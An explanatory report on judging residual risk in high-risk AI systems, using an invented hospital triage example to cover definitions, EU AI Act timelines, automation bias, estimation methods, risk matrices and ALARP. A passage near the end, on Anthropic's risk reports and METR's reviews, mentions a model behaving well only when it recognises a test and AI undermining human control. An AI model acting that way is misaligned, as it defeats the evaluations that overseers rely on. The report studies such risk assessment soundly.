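# Residual risk in high-risk AI systems: acceptance, further safeguards and insurance

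## What residual risk is and who has to judge it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Engineers, doctors and insurers have long worked with the idea, because very few safeguards prevent every accident. For AI systems, it matters most where a mistake can injure people or cause them to lose a job or be refused a loan. Such systems are often called high-risk, meaning that a law or policy imposes special requirements on them because of the harm they could do. Someone has to assess the remaining risk and decide whether the system may be used.

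The people who decide whether a residual risk is acceptable seldom bear it themselves. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes residual risk as falling directly on end users and on affected people and communities. For example, a patient in an emergency department did not choose the software that orders the queue and will probably never see its test results.

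### A hospital with invented numbers

A hypothetical hospital group sees 50,000 emergency patients a year, and its nurses rank them by urgency. Working alone, the nurses rank 20 urgent patients a year too low, and one in five of these, or 4 a year, suffers serious harm.

The group is thinking of buying an AI system to do the ranking. Without safeguards, the system would rank 50 urgent patients too low, causing 10 serious harms. A nurse checking its rankings would catch 80% of the errors, leaving 10 wrong rankings and 2 serious harms.

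| Who ranks the patients | Urgent patients too low in the ranking, per year | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 20 | 4 |
| AI system without safeguards | 50 | 10 |
| AI system with a nurse check | 10 | 2 |

The table leaves out another risk from the system. Each year there is a 2% chance of a faulty update at all the group's sites, which would seriously harm 30 people.

### Hazard, harm and risk

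The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) adopts the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) unchanged. It defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. In the hospital, the hazard is software that can put an urgent patient too far down the list, and the harm is what the patient suffers from waiting too long.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" gives an idea of the range. The definition, in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 3*, covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring system that rejects people because of their ethnicity can therefore do harm in the Act's sense without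 injuring anyone.

Two definitions of risk are in common use, and they lead to different judgements in practice. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard for risks that organisations face, known as ISO 31000, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. If a hospital's objectives are its budget and its waiting times, harm to a patient who never complains barely counts as a risk under ISO's definition, though it counts fully under the Act's. The hospital can remove most of this difference by making patient safety one of its objectives, but ISO's definition allows this without requiring it. The Act's definition is therefore safer for decisions about people outside the organisation.

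### Inherent and residual risk

Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguard. For wrong rankings in the hospital, the inherent risk is 10 serious harms a year and the residual risk is 2. ISO's vocabulary has no entry for inherent risk, perhaps because it describes a situation that should never occur. Nobody intends to run the hospital's system without the nurse check, for example. Inherent risk is still worth estimating because it shows how much depends on the check.

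The 4 serious harms under nurses alone come from the present arrangement, not the AI system, and serve as a baseline for comparison. NIST says that a system meant to support or replace human work needs such a baseline, but that one is hard to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, the software might well fail different patients from the ones the nurses fail now.

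The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means any step that modifies the risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists what organisations should do, defines it slightly differently, as the "sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this could exclude what remains of a risk that a safeguard has partly reduced, such as the hospital's 2 serious harms. NIST uses the ISO wording elsewhere in the framework, so it presumably means to include such remainders.

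Three other things are easy to confuse with residual risk.

According to a note in ISO's vocabulary, residual risk can contain unidentified risk. Suppose a triage system did badly with patients who describe their symptoms through an interpreter, and nobody had tested for it. Those patients would be in danger even though nobody had noticed the problem. A provider's list of remaining risks includes only known risks, so the true total may be higher.

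Uncertainty is a lack of information. The hospital's 2% is an estimate of the probability of a faulty update, and uncertainty concerns how far to trust that estimate. Better data on past updates would reduce the uncertainty but would not make patients safer. NIST warns that when an organisation cannot measure a risk, that does not show whether the risk is high or low.

Non-compliance is a breach of a rule, and it may endanger nobody, as when a provider files a document late. More importantly, obeying the rules does not remove all risk. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, analysed the 2021 proposal for the Act and found this assumption built into its design. Providers must meet requirements on matters such as data and human oversight, and Article 9, the rule on risk management, serves as a backup that makes them find the risks that remain and reduce them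 to an acceptable level. The final text has since replaced the proposal, but the distinction between non-compliance and residual risk holds.

### Four responses to a risk

NIST names four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting it. The vocabulary that accompanies ISO 31000 has a longer list, which is nearly the same as the one in *The Orange Book*, the UK Government's risk management guide for public bodies. Most of the extra items are ways of reducing a risk. The exception is taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, which has no counterpart among NIST's four and fits ISO's view that risk can have good effects.

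Avoiding a risk means deciding not to start the activity that creates it, or withdrawing from that activity. The hospital could decide not to buy the software and continue to rely on nurses alone. It would then have none of the software's risks, but it would still have 4 serious harms a year. In ISO's vocabulary, taking an opportunity and passing it up are both sources of risk.

Reducing a risk can mean removing its source, making the harmful event less likely, or making its consequences milder. The nurse check makes a wrong ranking less likely to go uncorrected. Reassessing waiting patients at set intervals would make the consequences milder, since staff would spot a patient who was getting worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cautions that controls do not always have the effect people assume, and that a treatment can create new risks. Both cautions apply to the nurse check. NIST observes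 that people often take AI systems to be more objective than humans, whether or not they are. A nurse who thinks so may stop checking the rankings carefully, and the 80% would then fall even though the software had not changed.

Transferring a risk moves its financial cost to someone else through insurance or a contract. ISO calls this "sharing", which is more accurate because an injured patient still bears the injury. How much of the cost moves depends on how clear and reliable the arrangement is, and the law can limit, forbid or require such arrangements.

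ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". So if nobody at the hospital has ever considered a faulty update, the hospital is exposed to that risk but has not accepted it. ISO blurs this distinction a little by allowing "retained risk" as another name for residual risk, which may include risks that nobody knows about. Accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review.

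In practice, organisations combine these responses. The hospital might use the nurse check to reduce the risk of wrong rankings, insure against part of the compensation, and accept the risk that is left. If any risk remains when a system goes into use, the organisation has to accept it, because a safeguard that works most of the time still lets some harm through, and insurance does not prevent that harm.

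### Provider, deployer and assessor

Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. In the hospital case, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital group. One organisation can be both, as the hospital group would be if it commissioned its own triage system and put it into service under its own name.

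Neither the company nor the hospital can judge the residual risk well alone. The company can test its software on old patient records, but it does not know how many nurses are on duty on a Sunday night. According to NIST, developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, and deployers may not realise that their own use brings risks the developer never considered. The developer may also keep its measurement methods to itself. The hospital's 80% figure depends mostly on its nurses and how much time they have, while the 2% figure depends largely on how the company tests and releases its updates. To judge the total risk, each side needs a number that the other is better placed to supply, which is a good reason for NIST's recommendation that organisations document residual risks for both the buyers of a system and its end users.

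Within each organisation, the decision needs a risk owner, which ISO defines as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. An engineer who can describe a danger but cannot stop a launch is therefore not a risk owner. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. In British public bodies, the senior official, or accounting officer, must ensure that proper risk processes exist. The UK Government also expects organisations to record the outcome of each risk evaluation and have it validated at the appropriate level.

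The assessor checks the judgement. NIST recommends regular assessments that involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, because independent review can counter internal bias and conflicts of interest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the broad models on which companies build many products, has a related separation of roles. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities within a provider: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The code does not govern hospital triage, but the separation would suit a hospital too. A manager who has promised the board shorter queues should not be the only person to check whether the software is safe enough.

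Under the AI Act, a conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an outside body called a notified body carries it out. A favourable result means only that the system met those requirements. The hospital still has to decide whether to use the system on its own patients, with its own staff.

NIST's framework does not set the threshold either. It calls for evidence that a system's residual risk stays within the organisation's risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk to reach its objectives. Where no law or sector rule sets that tolerance, two hospitals could follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same software. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is now revising it.

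### What "high-risk" means in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 6* lays out two ways an AI system can become high-risk under the Act. The first applies to a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The second applies to systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, includes credit scoring, risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", a category that includes the hospital's software.

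A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement first, and must document it and register the system. A provider of triage software might argue that its software merely prepares the nurse's decision. That argument looks weak if the software sets the order in which patients are seen, and it fails if the software profiles people, because a listed system that does so is always high-risk.

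Triage software may come under both routes. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline. The draft recognises that emergency triage systems may also qualify as medical devices, according to *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems under the AI Act*, a report from RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

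The route matters because the duties start on different dates, and none of them applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (those on the Annex III list) and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The main reasons lawmakers gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Under the regulation, a system on both routes follows the conformity assessment in product law, but the list of dates has no separate entry for it. A cautious triage provider would therefore plan for December 2027.

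If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the Act's high-risk duties begin, it may keep selling that type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline seems to cover only systems already on the market, since it appears in the paragraph on those systems, and new ones would have to meet the earlier dates. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital could thus buy an older triage model in 2029 to which the high-risk duties had never applied, and the hospital would have to do much of the work of judging its residual risk.

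## Estimating how much risk is left

The simplest way to estimate residual risk is a multiplication:

residual risk = inherent risk × (1 − control effectiveness)

Control effectiveness is the share of harmful events that a safeguard prevents in practice. The hospital's safeguard prevents 80% of 50 wrong rankings a year, which leaves 50 × (1 − 0.8) = 10 a year. These cause 2 serious harms.

The answer depends heavily on the 80%.

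| Share of errors nurses catch | Wrong rankings left per year | Serious harms per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 60% | 20 | 4 |
| 40% | 30 | 6 |

When nurses catch 60% of the errors, the hospital has 4 serious harms a year, the same as with nurses alone, so the software has made patients no safer. The fall from 80% to 60% doubles the harm because nurses now miss 40% of the errors instead of 20%. Very good safeguards are even more sensitive to small drops, since twice as many errors get through when a check catches 98% of them instead of 99%.

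The sum also ignores mistakes that the check introduces. A nurse can overrule a ranking that was correct. If nurses wrongly moved 10 urgent patients down the list in a year, the total would rise from 10 wrong rankings to 20, again with 4 serious harms. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, gives a formula that counts both kinds of error:

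team error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − P)

R is how often the nurse follows the software, A is the software's accuracy, and P is the nurse's own accuracy. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, the nurse alone would be right 80% of the time, and the nurse follows the software in 90% of cases. The team's error rate is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 6.5%, which is worse than the software's own 5%. This version of the formula assumes that the nurse is as likely to overrule good advice as bad. Having nurses check the software reduces errors only if they overrule bad advice much more often than good advice.

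### How well people check a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A real product would probably be wrong less often, which could make readers trust it even more.

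Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

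*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment on questions where the AI model had low confidence in its answer. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If triage nurses deferred that often, they would catch at most 39% of the software's errors, and the hospital would have about 6 serious harms a year. Some triage errors should be easier to spot than the model's errors in the experiment, since a nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe. Participants who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answer did not show the same overreliance. A hospital could likewise have nurses record their own ranking before they see the software's, though that would use some of the time the software was meant to save.

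Other studies are more encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people used an AI assistant to review requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes looked no different whether or not they had the chatbot's help. This suggests the doctors were not copying its text, but it does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

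The evidence closest to triage is an experiment by Kücking and colleagues, which Tajima summarises. They asked 223 physicians and nurses to assess wounds with AI advice. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy. Participants with longer work experience were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

These results vary too much for a hospital to rely on any of them. It would do better to measure its own nurses' catch rate by planting known errors in practice cases and counting how many they catch. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If nurses catch 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the true rate could still be 60%, the level at which the software stops being worthwhile. If they catch 80 out of 100, the interval is about 71% to 87%, which excludes 60%. Nurses may be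 more careful when they know they are being tested, so the result may overstate how many errors they would catch on an ordinary night shift.

Hospitals can also improve physicians' checks of AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional ChatGPT advice, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

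Formal compliance work can easily miss how well people catch a system's errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. It separates controls, which concern procedures and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a human operator can take over from the system at any time. A hospital could pass all seven even if its nurses catch only 40% of the system's errors.

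### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose the hospital adds a second AI model that flags suspicious rankings and, like the nurses, catches 80% of errors. If the nurses and this model miss errors independently of each other, 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2 wrong rankings a year remain. If the model misses exactly the errors the nurses miss, all 10 of those errors remain. The remaining risk therefore depends on what share of the errors missed by the nurses the model catches. If that share is 30%, 7 wrong rankings a year remain.

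Engineers call this common-cause failure, because a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. A wrong blood pressure reading in the patient's record could mislead the software, the nurse and the second model. A crowded night can have a similar effect, because nurses have less time to check when many patients are waiting.

There is some evidence that AI models share weaknesses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, most of them easy for people. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed only 11 times on the other three questions combined. Across all groups in which at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed attempts, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures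 had fallen on a random question in the group. Multiplying two models' miss rates would therefore overstate the benefit of a second AI check, although a second model would still catch some errors.

Agreement between models can also mislead the people who check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams gave up a correct answer more than 10% of the time when several AI systems gave the same wrong one, up from 1.7%. The traffic light in the physicians' trial came from the average rating of three models from different families. On a case that all three got wrong, it could have shown green for bad advice.

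### Changes after deployment

An estimate of residual risk describes a system as it was when tested, but the system can change without the hospital doing anything. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to build the test, and sent its traffic to a successor. If a triage product relied on a general model like this, a similar switch could immediately make its test results out of date.

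The mix of patients can also change. If a nearby children's hospital closed, the software might see many more children than its developers had planned for. If its errors rose from 50 to 75 a year and nurses still caught 80%, 15 wrong rankings would remain, with 3 serious harms. Buscemi and colleagues test for drift detection, which checks whether incoming data still resemble the data the system was built for. They also look for a way to hand control back to a person when the system fails.

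The number of times nurses correct the software is hard to interpret, though it is an obvious thing to monitor. At first they correct 40 of the software's 50 wrong rankings a year, or 80%. Suppose the number of corrections falls to 30. The software may now make about 38 errors a year, of which nurses still catch 80%, leaving about 8. Or it may still make 50 errors, of which nurses now catch only 60%, leaving 20. The hospital would have to repeat the test with planted errors to find out which had happened.

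### How many patients a test needs

By the rule of three, if a test finds no failures in n trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

With the nurse check, the hospital expects 10 wrong rankings among 50,000 patients, or 1 in 5,000. To show a rate that low, it would need about 15,000 patients without a single wrong ranking, which is nearly four months of admissions. A system with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 would average three wrong rankings in 15,000 patients and have only a 5% chance of passing the test by producing none. A system would need a true rate of about 1 in 22,000 to have an even chance of passing. If the hospital allows one wrong ranking, it needs about 24,000 patients to support the same claim.

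The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble future use, and that someone would notice a failure. The last assumption is doubtful in triage, because a patient ranked too low may recover anyway without anyone reviewing the ranking. The result is also weak evidence about small groups. If one patient in 100 uses an interpreter, 15,000 patients include only 150 who do, and finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for this group is below 1 in 50.

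The rule doesn't help with the faulty update, because the hospital would need 150 years without one to show that such updates happen in no more than 2% of years. The hospital has to base its estimate on other evidence, such as the provider's record with other customers and how the provider tests each release.

Common errors are much easier to measure. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33%, far above the invented hospital's rate. These figures may well include patients ranked as more urgent than they were. A sample of 500 patients would measure a rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points, whereas rare, severe errors require larger samples.

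### Right once and right every time

Most tests of AI models use each question only once, so they can miss a system that answers the same question differently at different times. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this inconsistency. It groups each question with three variants that change details such as names or the order of clauses, and each model attempted every question six times.

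The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small differences on a single try became large ones, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

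On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes. The occasional failures are harder to manage. If triage software always ranks a certain kind of patient wrongly, a good test can reveal this and the hospital can send those patients straight to a nurse. If it ranks them wrongly one time in six, a test that tries each case once will usually miss the problem. The hospital could run each test case several times, with small changes in the wording, and count a success only if the ranking is correct every time.

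The percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, a problem that would not affect software that uses only text and vital signs. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they answered each question only once, so the study cannot show whether people are more consistent than models.

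Even a perfect score in the study leaves some doubt. Most models got at least one answer right in each of the 136 groups, yet Kelly and colleagues give a 95% interval of 97.3% to 100% for that score. The rule of three gives almost the same lower limit, 97.8%.

### Risk matrices

Organisations without good numbers often use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The colour of the cell a risk falls into gives its priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that these colours may not reflect an underlying numerical ranking, though many people believe they do, according to *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009).

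Take a simple matrix with two levels on each side. A risk is likely if its probability is at least 10% a year, and severe if it would seriously harm at least 10 people. A risk that is neither is green, a risk that is one of the two is amber, and a risk that is both is red. Here are four invented risks:

| Risk | Probability per year | People seriously harmed | Expected harms per year | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
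| A | 8% | 7 | 0.56 | Green |
| B | 6% | 9 | 0.54 | Green |
| C | 12% | 3 | 0.36 | Amber |
| D | 3% | 12 | 0.36 | Amber |

Both amber risks are smaller than both green ones, so a manager who dealt with amber risks first would have the order backwards. A coin toss would get half of these comparisons right on average. Cox found that matrices can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated. This is common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents, which makes them less likely. The rating of risk D is defensible if one accident with 12 victims is considered worse than 12 separate accidents, which is a reasonable view, but that doesn't justify the rating of risk C.

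A matrix can also give very different risks the same rating. The hospital's wrong rankings cause 2 serious harms a year, and the faulty update causes 0.6 on average (2% of 30). Both are rated amber, though the first risk is more than three times as large. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than 10%.

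Matrices are cheap and quick, and they put a hospital's software, building and staffing risks on one page. They also get people talking about risks, which may be more useful than the ratings. These are real advantages when the alternative is no assessment. The ratings are less comparable than they look, though, because Cox also found that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. He recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind the ratings. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for fully numerical assessment with probability distributions. A sensible compromise is to sort a long list quickly with a matrix, then estimate numbers for any risk that could affect the decision, including some rated green.

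### Low estimates and well-supported ones

Two hospitals could each estimate 2 serious harms a year, one by copying the figure from a sales brochure and the other by testing its own nurses. The estimates are equally low, but only the second is well supported.

The same distinction matters at much higher stakes. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and judged it to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that judgement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But they did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and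 they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Given this doubt, any assessor would do well to ask whether the method would have shown the risk if it were high. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would produce reassuring results however dangerous it was. Tests of triage software can have a similar problem. If a provider tests the software on old records and treats the nurses' past rankings as the correct answers, software that repeats the nurses' mistakes will get a perfect score.

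An estimate can also rest on too little evidence. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from AI systems automating research and development as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

The assessor's access also matters. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

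Estimating the remaining risk is difficult partly because the field is new. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A hospital has less excuse for a poorly supported estimate, because people can count wrong rankings. It could record 2 serious harms a year, with a range of about 1.3 to 2.9 based on a test with 100 planted errors. Whoever applies the hospital's acceptability criteria (its rules for which risks it may accept) would then know how far to trust the figure. The entry for the faulty update might have to read "2% a year, provider's estimate, not tested".

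## Tests for calling a residual risk acceptable

Someone has to compare the estimate of 2 serious harms a year with a rule to decide whether the hospital may use the software. The choice of rule can change the decision.

Suppose the hospital group could add a second clinical review, in which another clinician rechecks the rankings after the nurse. It would cost €3 million a year and prevent one of the 2 remaining serious harms, a benefit the group values at €2 million. Six tests, including ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), give different answers about whether the residual risk is acceptable.

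| Test | Rule | Must the hospital add the second review? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Nobody may face a risk above a set level | No, if the risk is already below that level |
| Plain cost-benefit | Add a safeguard if it is worth more than it costs | No, because €3m buys a benefit of €2m |
| ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 | Add a safeguard unless it costs more than three times what it is worth | Yes, because the limit is €6m |
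| Technical possibility | Add every safeguard that reduces the risk | Yes, whatever the cost |
| Benefit against risk | Accept a risk if the system's benefits outweigh it | Not if the benefits outweigh 2 serious harms and the review is impracticable |
| Comparison | Do no more harm than the arrangement being replaced | No, because nurses alone have 4 serious harms |

### Acceptable, tolerable, accepted and safe

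A residual risk is acceptable if it meets the organisation's acceptability criteria. It is accepted once someone with the authority to take it decides to do so. A risk can be one without the other. For example, a manager in a hurry may accept a risk that fails the criteria.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), calls a risk "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits and is confident that someone is controlling it properly. Some people may still have reservations about the risk. HSE uses "broadly acceptable" for much smaller risks, the kind people treat as trivial in daily life. If the hospital calls its 2 serious harms tolerable in this sense, it has to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce them.

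CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* describes "tolerable risk" as one of the most contentious issues in the revision of the main standard on machinery safety. The EU's machinery law does not recognise the term and refers to "residual risk" instead. European trade unions want the standard to match the law, since a manufacturer could otherwise meet the standard's idea of a tolerable risk and still fail to meet its legal duties.

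"Safe" is the most misleading of the four words. ISO 14971 (2019), the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A device can therefore meet this definition and still injure some patients. Most patients who hear that triage software is safe will probably think it doesn't make dangerous mistakes, so the hospital would do better to tell them how often it does.

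### A fixed ceiling

HSE suggests limiting a person's yearly risk of death from an activity to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who face the risk for society's benefit. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

The case for a ceiling on risk is that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection. Without a ceiling, a large enough benefit to others could justify exposing a few people to extreme danger.

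HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite" in practice, partly because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers and 1 in 389,000 service workers in Britain died at work. Both rates are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

The hospital's software would pass too. Even if every serious harm were a death, 2 deaths among 50,000 patients would be a risk of 1 in 25,000. If nurses caught only half of the software's errors, there would be 5 serious harms a year, which would reach the public limit. The software would still pass at 4.5 harms a year, which is more than the 4 that nurses cause when working alone.

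The calculated risk depends on which patients the hospital counts. Only urgent patients can be harmed by being ranked too low. If 5,000 of the 50,000 patients were urgent, their risk would be 1 in 2,500, which is four times the limit. HSE usually calculates risk for a hypothetical person with some fixed relation to the hazard, and for triage that should be an urgent patient. Including non-urgent patients, such as those with sprained ankles, lowers the figure without protecting anyone. But by the stricter calculation, triage by nurses alone would also exceed the limit, at 1 in 1,250, and the hospital would have no permissible way to rank its patients.

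An accident that harms many people can also fall within a limit on individual risk. The faulty update has a 2% yearly probability and would harm 30 people at once, but the risk to each patient is only about 1 in 83,000. HSE has a separate criterion under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE limits the criterion to major industrial sites, so the hospital could not simply adopt it. The hospital could set its own limit for accidents that harm many patients, and the update's yearly probability of 1 in 50 would deserve close attention under any such limit.

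HSE has numbers only for deaths. They are no help in deciding how many qualified applicants a hiring system may wrongly reject.

### Plain cost-benefit

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, the hospital would reject the second review because it costs €1 million more than it is worth. This is less callous than it can sound, because the hospital could spend the money on other patients. If €3 million spent on extra night nurses would prevent two serious harms, spending it on the review instead would leave one more patient seriously harmed.

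That argument works only if the hospital spends the money on something better. If the €3 million goes towards a budget deficit, the patient who suffers the extra harm gets little in return.

The result also depends on the value the hospital puts on a serious harm. The hospital rejects the review at €2 million and accepts it at anything above €3 million. Savings also affect the result. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, in which HSE describes how its inspectors of hazardous industries weigh such costs, deducts an organisation's own gains from the cost of a safeguard. If the reviewers also prevented unnecessary admissions worth €1.2 million a year, the net cost would fall to €1.8 million and the review would pass.

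HSE raises the more basic objection that cost-benefit analysis puts no upper limit on risk. The nurse check prevents 8 serious harms a year, a benefit the hospital values at €16 million. If the check cost €17 million, plain cost-benefit analysis would count against it. And if the software saved enough money elsewhere, the hospital could end up running it without the check, with 10 serious harms a year.

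### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP means reducing a risk to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable". The idea comes from the British legal duty to do what is "reasonably practicable", which the Court of Appeal explained in *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* reproduces the court's test, under which the owner may leave out a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owner must show this disproportion, and HSE also cites the court's view that the sacrifice counts for less as the risk gets greater.

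HSE turned this into a simple calculation. In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE's guidance that a pipeline operators' association has published, a safeguard is not worth adding if:

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The second review would cost €3 million, which is 1.5 times its €2 million benefit. With a disproportion factor of 3, the hospital must add the review and could refuse only if it cost more than €6 million.

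No formula gives the factor. HSE describes rules of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Any of these factors would require the hospital to add the review. However, the draft checklist allows factors from just above 1, so a reluctant hospital could argue for 1.4 and avoid spending the €3 million. It would struggle to justify such a low factor for patients who did not choose the risk.

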